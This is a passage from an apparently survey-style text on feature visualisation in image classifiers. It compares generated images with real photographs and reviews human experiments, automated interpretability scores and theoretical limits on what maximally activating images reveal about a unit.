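A generator makes the images look almost real, but it can remove the main advantage of searching over pixels, which is being able to add fur without adding eyes. Suppose one number in the generator's input code controls how much dog appears, so that raising it adds fur and eyes in equal amounts. If a unit responds only to fur, the search raises that number, and eyes appear as well. This again makes it hard to tell apart features that occur together in the training photographs.

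Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image generated for a lawn mower unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This is reasonable when the image comes from a search over pixels. But if it comes from a generator trained on ImageNet, the grass may be there because lawn mowers usually stand on grass in ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues avoided learned priors because they consider it impossible to separate what the explained network contributes from what the generator contributes.

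Some evidence suggests that the explained network contributes a good deal to the image. The same generator produced clear images for an AlexNet trained on scenes, even though the generator had been trained only on ImageNet. The images for units inside that AlexNet resembled the results Zhou, Khosla and colleagues obtained by covering parts of real photographs. For CaffeNet, the generated images often agreed with those from multifaceted visualisation.

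Other results depend on the generator. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the classifier itself has learned the overall structure of objects, but the choice of generator at least determines whether that structure is visible. Image quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's. Faces came out badly, so a poor image of a face doesn't mean that the unit represents faces poorly.

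### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, often following a text prompt. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for the words of that prompt. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier's gradient is used to adjust the word choices. They call the method data-free because it doesn't need the classifier's training data, although Stable Diffusion and the language model were trained on a great deal of other data.

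They compared prompts for 30 ImageNet classes. Half of these classes had "core" cues, which belong to the object, and half had "spurious" cues, such as a typical background. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that activated the intended class.

| Prompt | Spurious cues | Core cues |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33.2 | 47.7 |
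| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For classes with core cues, the class name does almost as well as DEXTER. Stable Diffusion can already draw most objects, so a convincing picture of one reveals little about the classifier. The 20-point gain for classes with spurious cues is more informative, because the search found words outside the class name that matter to this classifier. But each average covers only 15 classes, and the standard deviations in that column are above 30.

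A prompt can only express what words can describe. In *A Distributional View*, Zhou and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for many features inside a network, and their method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt. At each step, it estimates what the finished image will look like, measures the feature's activation on that estimate, and moves the noisy image along the gradient. The aim is to draw images with the probability

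q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βa(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x under the diffusion model and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose that 90% of the model's images show dogs, with an activation of 1, and 10% show carpets, with an activation of 3. With β = 1, carpets make up 45% of the results, and with β = 2, they make up 86%. An image that the diffusion model never produces has p(x) = 0, and no value of β will make it appear. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

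EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer were compared on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model, with each method tuned to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The similar activations are a useful safeguard, since all the images activate the feature. But the raters' descriptions could not be checked against a known answer, and a clear concept scores well even if the diffusion model, rather than the feature, supplied it. The raters also didn't score, for comparison, the real images that activate each feature most.

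Another of their experiments shows why a similar activation isn't enough. They also guided the image towards a text prompt and strengthened this guidance in several steps. The match with the prompt rose from about 4 to 41 and the content of the image changed greatly, yet the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They meant this as a warning against mixing a feature with an outside task. The result also suggests that a strong prior could change much of what an image shows without lowering the activation.

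### Testing whether a detail matters

One can test whether a detail comes from the prior by changing it and measuring the activation again, as with a detail of a real photograph. If a generated lawn mower stands on grass, for example, one can replace the grass with something equally plausible, such as gravel, and separately change an area of similar size elsewhere as a control.

Suppose the activation starts at 20. If replacing the grass with gravel gives 19.8, the unit hardly depends on the grass, which probably came from the generator. If the activation falls to 12 with gravel but only to 19.5 with the control change, the unit does respond to the grass, unless the gravel itself lowers the activation. Trying several replacements, such as sand and paving, would help rule this out.

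A simpler check is to run the generator without the unit, or with a different one. A detail that still appears is weak evidence about the unit. In the DEXTER experiment, the images made from the class name alone provide this check.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran a version of the test in the opposite direction. DEXTER also produces a text report on each class, and they added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which supports the reports. But changing a prompt can also alter the rest of the picture, so this test is less precise than changing only one detail.

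### Generating a picture for an average activation

Data can also determine what to visualise, rather than how the picture looks. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position per photograph. This gave a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. They arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and divided the map into a grid. They then averaged the lists in each cell and generated an image whose activations point in the same direction as the average.

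In an activation atlas, the photographs determine which combinations of channels appear, and activation maximisation with the usual hand-written corrections produces the pictures. In the map for a middle layer, one region shows animal heads, and others show fur, water, text and fruit. The atlas can't show a combination that none of the photographs produces. A grid that is too coarse can also hide patterns, because the average of two different ones may resemble neither. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough.

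The researchers tested some of their ideas from the atlas by editing real photographs. In the atlas, the network seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They then tried ten such patches, for several pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs each, and the network's classification changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs. They chose the patches by hand, so this doesn't show how often an atlas is right, but pasting in an object does test an idea about the network independently of how the generated picture looks.

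### Turning a feature up or down

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, combine top-activating images with edited versions of real photographs. They study sparse autoencoder features in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. In the patches of a photograph where a feature is most active, they change the transformer's activations h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the feature's activation and w is its direction. With γ = 1 nothing changes, γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 2 doubles it. After the last layer, a decoder that has learned to rebuild images from the transformer's activations turns the result into a picture. The photograph and the decoder supply most of what the viewer sees, and the feature's direction supplies the difference between the "up" and "down" versions.

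For example, the images that activated one feature most strongly showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might also have represented the tail's pose or flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues took 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset, with five pairs of new photographs per feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to predict which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The averages in the last column cover both transformers and four datasets.

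| Evidence given to the language model | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and edited versions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and low-activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Adding real images with low activations to the top images helped the language model by about five points. Adding the edited versions to both kinds of real image helped in seven of the eight cases, but only by about one point on average. Anyone who has ranked a dataset can get the low-activation images without a decoder. The result may not hold for people, who might make better or worse use of the edited versions.

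Gu and colleagues also checked whether the feature's activation moved in the intended direction. It did so in only 64.4% of cases for features of single patches, and in 87.0% for features of the token that summarises the whole image. An edited picture labelled "feature turned up" can therefore be misleading, and it's worth measuring the activation again before interpreting the change.

### Showing generated images to animals and people

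Neuroscientists can test a generated image on a real visual system, which is independent of the network that produced the image. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) cites an earlier study in which images generated through a network drove neurons in macaque V4, a visual area of the brain. Other groups have used learned generators and diffusion models to study the brain's visual system.

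Shinkle and Lescroart used fMRI recordings, which measure brain activity through changes in blood flow, of people watching films. They fitted a weighted sum of activations from Inception V3, an image classifier, to the response of each small volume of the brain. They then treated this sum as the unit and maximised it in 2,500 steps, using a wave-based search and random changes to the image but no learned generator. The images for a face-selective region contained eyes and other parts of faces, and those for scene-selective regions contained buildings and streets.

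Two people viewed images made for five brain regions. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. Four people then viewed images made from the average predictions for four others. This time the difference was significant in three regions, including those for faces and bodies.

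These images, made without a realistic prior, affected the intended regions. But the experiment tested whole images, so a region's response to a picture with eyes, a mouth and coloured patterns doesn't show which of these matters. The experiment also compared the images only with those made for other regions, so it doesn't show whether the generated faces produce a stronger response in the face region than photographs of faces do.

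## Which kind of image better helps people predict what a unit will do?

Real photographs are more helpful than generated images when people have to predict which of two new photographs will strongly activate a unit. This advantage is large and has held up in several experiments and networks, but it disappears when people have to predict how covering part of a photograph will change the activation.

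People can sometimes beat chance on such tasks without any explanation, so a high score alone doesn't show that an explanation helped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside AI systems, therefore defines the utility of an explanation as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

### Two photographs and eighteen reference images

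Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiments of this kind on units inside a network, rather than on its final output, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used channels of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as weakly as possible. Two photographs, called queries, appear between the two sets, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the channel strongly. The screen then shows the right answer.

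The reference images are either all generated or all real. The generated ones come from the method of Olah and colleagues, including the diversity term, and for the weakly activating ones the search minimizes the unit's activation. The real ones come from the two ends of a ranking of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by activation. The queries are always real and come from the same two ends. The strong query, for example, ranked between 91st and 110th. Borowski and colleagues chose such an easy task because they wanted to know how much the images could help at best.

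In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with generated references and 92 ± 2% with real ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the utility was about 32 points for generated images and 42 for real ones. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with real references.

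The second experiment had 23 participants, 80 channels and four ways of presenting the references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people, each of whom saw only one kind of reference (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Experiment | Participants | Generated references | Real references |
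|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strong reference only | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat of the first | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

The scores for real references are fairly stable as long as people see the full set, while those for generated references vary widely. Borowski and colleagues don't explain the drop from 82% to 72%. The second experiment used different channels and fewer trials for each way of presenting the references, and it included 13 lay people. Expertise is probably not the main reason, because experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

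A common worry is that researchers publish only their best generated images. The first experiment therefore included nine channels chosen because their generated images looked easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant, whether the reference images were real or generated. People also still did better with real images, which shows that the advantage of real images isn't merely due to poor generated images for the random channels. However, nine channels and ten people are too few to prove that selection is harmless.

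Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the generated images were as an explanation of strongly activating photographs. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though the three channels had been picked for their clarity. A few participants said the generated images were exhausting to understand. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

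### Do real queries favour real references?

The comparison may unfairly favor real references, because the queries are also real photographs. Suppose a channel responds to curved red edges, and nearly all the photographs that activate it most strongly show strawberries on a plate. If one of the queries also shows strawberries, a person with real references can pick it without noticing the red edges. A person with generated references sees red curves and has a better idea of what the channel responds to, but may still hesitate to pick the strawberries.

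Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, so the test should use natural inputs. They add that, according to supporters of generated images, these images can show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they needn't look natural. If so, the extra precision should help people predict the unit's response to a photograph, but it didn't in this experiment.

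The reply justifies the task as a measure of practical help with photographs like those in the dataset, but people may still have chosen the right photograph for the wrong reason. In the strawberry example, someone who simply matches strawberries could choose correctly but would mispredict the channel's response to a red car. Testing whether people know which part of a picture matters requires changing only that part.

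### Do generated images isolate causes?

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran such a test in 2021. They started from the claim, made by Olah and colleagues among others, that generated images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside it. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how removing it would affect the unit's response.

The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two versions of each by covering a square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, with the average colour of the pixels underneath. A program tried all positions for the square and kept the one that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest. Participants saw both versions next to nine reference images and tried to choose the version that activated the channel more.

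The experiment covered 18 channels and involved 323 online participants. The analysis used 50 participants in each of five groups:

- One group saw generated images.
- Another saw real images.
- A third saw four generated and five real images.
- A fourth saw real images in which everything was blurred except the patch that activated the channel most.
- The last group saw no references at all.

People with generated images were right 67% or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 66% to 67% for people with the other three kinds of reference and 60% for people without references. The improvement from having references was statistically significant, but the differences between the kinds of reference were not. The two lead researchers, who understood the task perfectly, also did every trial and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants,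 so lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the low scores.

Some parts of a photograph matter to many channels, so people can beat chance even without references to show them what a particular channel responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that need no references. The first picks the version with the square farther from the centre. The second picks the version that hides less of the main object, and the third picks the one whose square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky. The fourth uses a model of human eye movements to pick the version that hides less of what people tend to look at.

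The object rule and the plain-area rule each scored about 63%. The network learned to classify ImageNet photographs, most of which have a main object, so covering the object usually lowers activation more than covering the sky does. Participants' decisions agreed most with the eye-movement rule.

The utility of the generated images is about seven points when measured against no references, but only four or five when measured against the better rules, and even that may be too high. Three of the researchers had labelled the main object in each of the 180 photographs, and they were so unsure about 58 of them that the analysis replaced their answers with coin tosses. When the researchers used the majority vote of the three instead, the object rule scored 70%, more than the online participants achieved with any references.

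This is good evidence against the claim that generated images give people much better insight into causes than real ones do. It is weaker evidence that generated images never isolate a cause, because the covered square is large. If a channel responds to a dog's fur but not to its eyes, a square over the dog's head hides both, so knowing which one matters doesn't help people predict the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the relevant part of an image. Comparing a small square over the eyes with one over a patch of fur would be a more direct test, but small squares would often change the activation only slightly, and people in the study tended to do worse when the two versions of an image had similar activations.

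The square itself can also change the activation. To check for this, the researchers compared the network's top five predictions for the covered and uncovered photographs, and found some agreement for 97.8% of them. This makes a serious distortion unlikely, but it is weak evidence about how the square affects a single channel.

Real images also did no better than generated ones in the occlusion task, although they had led by 10 to 19 points in the other task when people saw the full set of references. One possible reason is that both occlusion queries come from the same photograph, so people can't choose the one that looks more like the references overall. If so, part of the earlier lead came from general resemblance, as the objection suggests. The other possibility is that the occlusion task is too hard to reveal any difference between the two kinds of image. The results with blurred references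 fit this second explanation slightly better, since even showing people which part of each reference mattered did not raise their scores.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

The experiments so far all used one network, the one for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. Newer networks, with more units and more training data, might have clearer units, or generated images might work better in other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the task with two different photographs to nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had learned from 400 million images with captions instead of about a million labelled photographs.

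They recruited over 1,900 people online and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units; 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The settings for generating images had been tuned for GoogLeNet, so they adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each network to make the images activate their units about equally well. They found no generally accepted method for generating images for vision transformers, and they rejected a published one because a step in it seemed hard to justify. The comparison of generated and real images therefore mainly covers convolutional networks.

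Real images helped people more than generated ones in every network where both were tested. People scored about 80% with real references whatever the network, but their scores with generated references tended to be lower for networks that classify more accurately. One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Such a network should produce less noise during gradient ascent, and its generated images did help people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though still far less than real images.

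Zimmermann and colleagues then made the queries less extreme for two of the networks, while keeping the references the same. In the "medium" version, the strong query came from the 99th percentile, so only about one image in a hundred activated the unit more. Scores with real references fell sharply, and scores with generated references fell almost to chance. With real references, they also tested queries from the 95th and 85th percentiles, and people did worse still. Some units that were easy in the original task were no longer easy with less extreme queries.

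This may be unfair because the less extreme photographs could show something different from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues disagree because each unit's activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly. But a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture. A channel like conv5₂, which prefers dogs to flowers, could have both in one smooth tail, with dogs at the far end and flowers closer to the peak. A person who had seen only dogs would then fail to predict the channel's response to a flower.

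In either case, a score of 80% or 90% on extreme photographs is little evidence of how well people can predict a unit's response across the rest of its range. Even the 85th percentile is well above the middle. No version asked people which of two moderately activating photographs activates a unit more, a comparison they would have to make for many of the Monarch butterfly photographs that Gale and colleagues studied.

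### Choosing by elimination

Participants in this task also see weakly activating references, which can reveal the answer. If all the weak references and one of the queries show corn, a person can pick the other query without knowing what the unit responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They replaced the strongly activating references in trials from the 2023 study with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. If people relied on the strong references, they should have scored 50% without them. But 62 people scored 60.0% on units of a ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% on units of a vision transformer.

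These baselines are high enough to reverse a comparison between two models. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand than the transformer because it scored 83% to the transformer's 80%. Colin and colleagues put the transformer ahead, at 27 points above its new baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

The same problem could affect the comparison of real and generated images. People can match the weak query to real photographs that resemble it, but may find it harder to match to generated images that minimise a unit's activation. Elimination can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of the four presentations in the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues had no weak references, and real images were still better in both. Real images led by nine points with a single strong reference and by 19 with the full set. Elimination may account for some of that difference,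 although the full set also contained more strong references.

### Replacing the human judges

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that solves the same task by comparing images.

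The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to rate the similarity of two images as people do. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query q and a set of references E. The strong and weak queries are q⁺ and q⁻, and the strong and weak references are E⁺ and E⁻. The program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

This is large if the strong query looks more like the strong references than the weak query does, relative to the weak references. A standard S-shaped function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns D into a probability of choosing correctly:

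p = σ(αD)

The constant α sets how quickly certainty grows with the difference in similarity. The researchers fitted only this number to human answers, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

Suppose that the similarities are as follows.

| Query | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
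|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weak | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

Then D is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. The paper gives α as 0.16. The program presumably divides D by α, which in this example gives σ(2.5), or 92%. If it multiplied them instead, and the similarities lie between −1 and 1, no probability could exceed 66%, yet some units have an average score of 99%.

The score agrees well with human results. Across the units from the 2023 study, its correlation with the share of people who answered correctly was 0.80. Each unit's share comes from only about 30 people, so even a perfect measure would reach about 0.82. When the results were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98.

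Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. From each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other. The 236 people who then did the task did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation because the predictions were made before people did the task.

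The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Human judges would have cost about $250 million at the price per unit estimated for GoogLeNet. Networks that classify more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the same trade-off appeared during training. This extends the earlier finding, from nine networks, that better performance doesn't make individual units easier to interpret.

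A program that only compares how pictures look can therefore predict how well people will do. This shows that the task doesn't require knowing which feature activates the unit, though it doesn't prove that people solve it the way the program does. In the strawberry example, the program would get the right answer because pictures of strawberries look alike.

The program can also benefit from elimination. Suppose both queries have a similarity of 0.40 to the strong references, but the strong query has a similarity of 0.30 to the weak references and the weak query has 0.45. D is then 0.15, and the program gives a probability of 72%, even though the strong references did not help distinguish the queries.

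Zimmermann and colleagues used real images as references for their main results because people had found those most helpful. The score depends on the kind of reference. It can also be computed with generated images, so it could be used to screen new ways of generating them with little effort. But it would still favour general resemblance, so a generator could score well just by copying the look of top-ranked photographs.

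### Do newer generated images change the ranking?

The 2020 and 2021 experiments used images generated with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and the 2023 experiments used an adjusted version of it. Borowski and colleagues said that their result might not hold for other methods. Newer methods such as MACO produce images that people find easier to use, but to change the ranking, a new method has to beat real photographs, not just older generated images.

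None of the recent studies shows this. Görgün and colleagues had people assess VITAL in several ways besides the comparison with real patches. When participants rated how well an image fitted a given word, VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as other methods. When they described images in their own words, their descriptions were closer to the correct class for VITAL's images. VITAL also did best in a further study based on earlier tests in which people choose between options. These tests all compared VITAL with other generated images.

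In the EnergyDPS study, Zhou and colleagues also used two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, as raters. Both agreed with the human raters that EnergyDPS gave the clearest images. The raters' descriptions of each feature were also more alike with EnergyDPS, but no rater had to predict an activation.

People can find a feature clear but interpret it inaccurately, as Colin and colleagues found when they replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The study tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants described DINOv2's features most confidently, but they were worst at locating them, and their descriptions agreed least with one another. A high clarity rating may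 therefore mean only that people settled quickly on an interpretation.

Participants can't answer the new tasks by elimination, because there is no second photograph to rule out. The tasks would be well suited to comparing generated and real images again, but Colin and colleagues did not do this. They showed every participant a MACO image, nine real images and heat maps of the real images together, so we can't tell from the results which of these helped. In the direct comparisons made so far, real photographs have helped people predict a unit's behavior better than generated images have.

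### Unusual inputs and faulty networks

Apart from the covered squares, the queries in these prediction experiments came from ImageNet, so the experiments don't test how well people can predict a unit's response to an X-ray, a cartoon or a photograph altered to mislead the network. Real references from ImageNet could lose much of their advantage on such images, because fewer of the images would resemble them. Generated images might do better if they show the feature itself, or worse if they mostly show patterns that no real input contains. To test this, an experiment would only have to take its queries from a different source and keep both kinds of reference.

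Predicting an activation is also different from repairing a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a separate measure, debugging utility, as the probability that people fix an error with an explanation minus the probability that they fix it without one. If 30 out of 100 engineers could correct a fault unaided and 45 could with reference images, the debugging utility would be 15 percentage points. None of the experiments with people measured debugging utility.

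Images that help people predict a unit's activity may not help them debug the network. Suppose a network mistakes huskies for wolves whenever the picture contains snow. Nine photographs of snow may let people predict when a certain channel will be active, but an engineer still has to find that channel among thousands and show that the network uses it to decide between huskies and wolves.

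## Do generated images show how the network handles real inputs?

A generated image and a photograph can activate the same unit equally strongly through different earlier units. For example, a photograph of a cat might activate the "cat" unit because earlier units respond to its paws and whiskers, while a generated image might produce the same activation through units that respond to fine stripes. The generated image would then reveal little about how the network recognises real cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether something like this happens. They suggest that this difference in processing may be one reason people predict activations better from photographs than from generated images.

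### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit corresponds to a known class. They generated images for these units with the method of Olah and colleagues, ran these images and real photographs through the network, and recorded the activations in every layer. If the network processes a generated image of a cat the way it processes a photograph of one, both should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers.

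To compare a layer's responses to two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the units' activations, not their size. For example, if four units have activations of 9, 6, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 5, 7, 2 and 0 for another, only the top two units swap places, and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation would be 1 if the orders were the same and 0 if they were unrelated.

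The raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of unrelated things have something in common. They therefore put it on a scale between two baselines:

score = (s_generated − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_different is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, and s_generated is the average correlation between generated images and photographs of the same class. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.25.

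InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years. The researchers instead picked ten classes at random, generated ten images for each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The scores were near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a generated image was about as similar to photographs of its own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. Scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

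The rise at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search raised the activation of a unit in the last layer. The activations just before that layer therefore have to favour the right class to some extent, whatever happened in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network reached them in the same way.

The low scores in the earliest layers, however, are less damaging than they look. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. A cat on the left of one photograph therefore doesn't match a cat on the right of another, and in an early layer two cats may be hardly more alike than a cat and a pizza. If the two baselines were 0.22 and 0.20, the full scale from 0 to 1 would represent a difference in correlation of only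 0.02. The researchers dropped a few layers in which the baselines differed by less than 0.01. They also accept that a generated image may have different edges and textures from a photograph. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because units there respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with real cats.

### Are the images merely unusual?

Generated images look unlike anything in ImageNet, but an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain their low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by calculating new baselines from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than generated images were to ImageNet photographs,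 except in the last few layers.

This control compares NINCO photographs with other NINCO photographs, so it doesn't test how a pencil sketch of a cat would compare with photographs of cats. A sketch has no colour or fur texture, so it might also score low in many layers, even though people can easily recognise the cat. Running sketches through the same test would help separate differences in style from differences in what activates the unit.

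The experiment also covers only one network and one way of generating images. Newer methods may do better. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, probably would, because it is designed to match the activations of real photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a generated image. If an image activates the unit through parts of the network that photographs of the class don't use, it can't explain how the network processes those photographs. But similar activations don't reveal which part of the picture the unit responds to. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic generated cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. The real photographs that activate the unit most strongly pass by definition, and they can mislead in the same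 way.

In this example, an image of grass alone would be the better explanation, but it would score lower because, without the cow, it would be less similar to the photographs. A method meant to separate causes from what merely accompanies them therefore shouldn't be expected to score 1. Scores near 0 are still a problem, because even an image of grass alone should have more in common with photographs of cows on grass than with photographs of pizza.

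Generated images can also push activations far beyond the usual range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an example from a model that predicts brain responses. An image generated for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, produced a predicted response about four times as strong as the one to a colour portrait. The factor is rough because it is based on one portrait. The researchers also warn that the stronger response doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

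### What the extremes leave open

Even a generated image that passes the check shows only where the activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this reveals little about the activation for other inputs. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an input x whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we know the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as those activations, f_max and f_min, and want to predict f(x) for some other input.

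One safe guess is the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule for making predictions can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any rule, there is another unit f′ with the same two extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min)/2

Two simple units, based on functions from the proof, show why. Let x be how strongly a line bends, from 0 for a straight line to 1 for a full arc. The "late" unit has the activation max(0, 2x − 1), and the "early" unit has the activation min(1, 2x).

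| Bend x | Late unit | Early unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, for a straight line and their highest, 1, for a full arc, so the same two images show the extremes of both. (Each unit also has a flat stretch at one extreme, but tilting it very slightly would make the extremes unique and barely change the other values.) For a half-bent line, the late unit's activation is 0 and the early unit's is 1. Guessing 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them. From the two images, we can't even tell whether the activation for a half-bent line is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

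Knowing more about the unit could rule out one of the two possibilities. Geirhos and colleagues considered ten cases, from knowing nothing about the unit to knowing that its output never changes.

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its activation, at least approximately? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
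| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | Not in general | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
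| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that a unit consists of straight pieces or never falls doesn't help, because both are true of the late and early units. A limit on steepness can help. If we knew that the activation never rises faster than x, only the straight line f(x) = x could get from 0 to 1, and we could predict every value in between. For convex units, the guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half, so some rule might beat the midpoint but can't be arbitrarily accurate.

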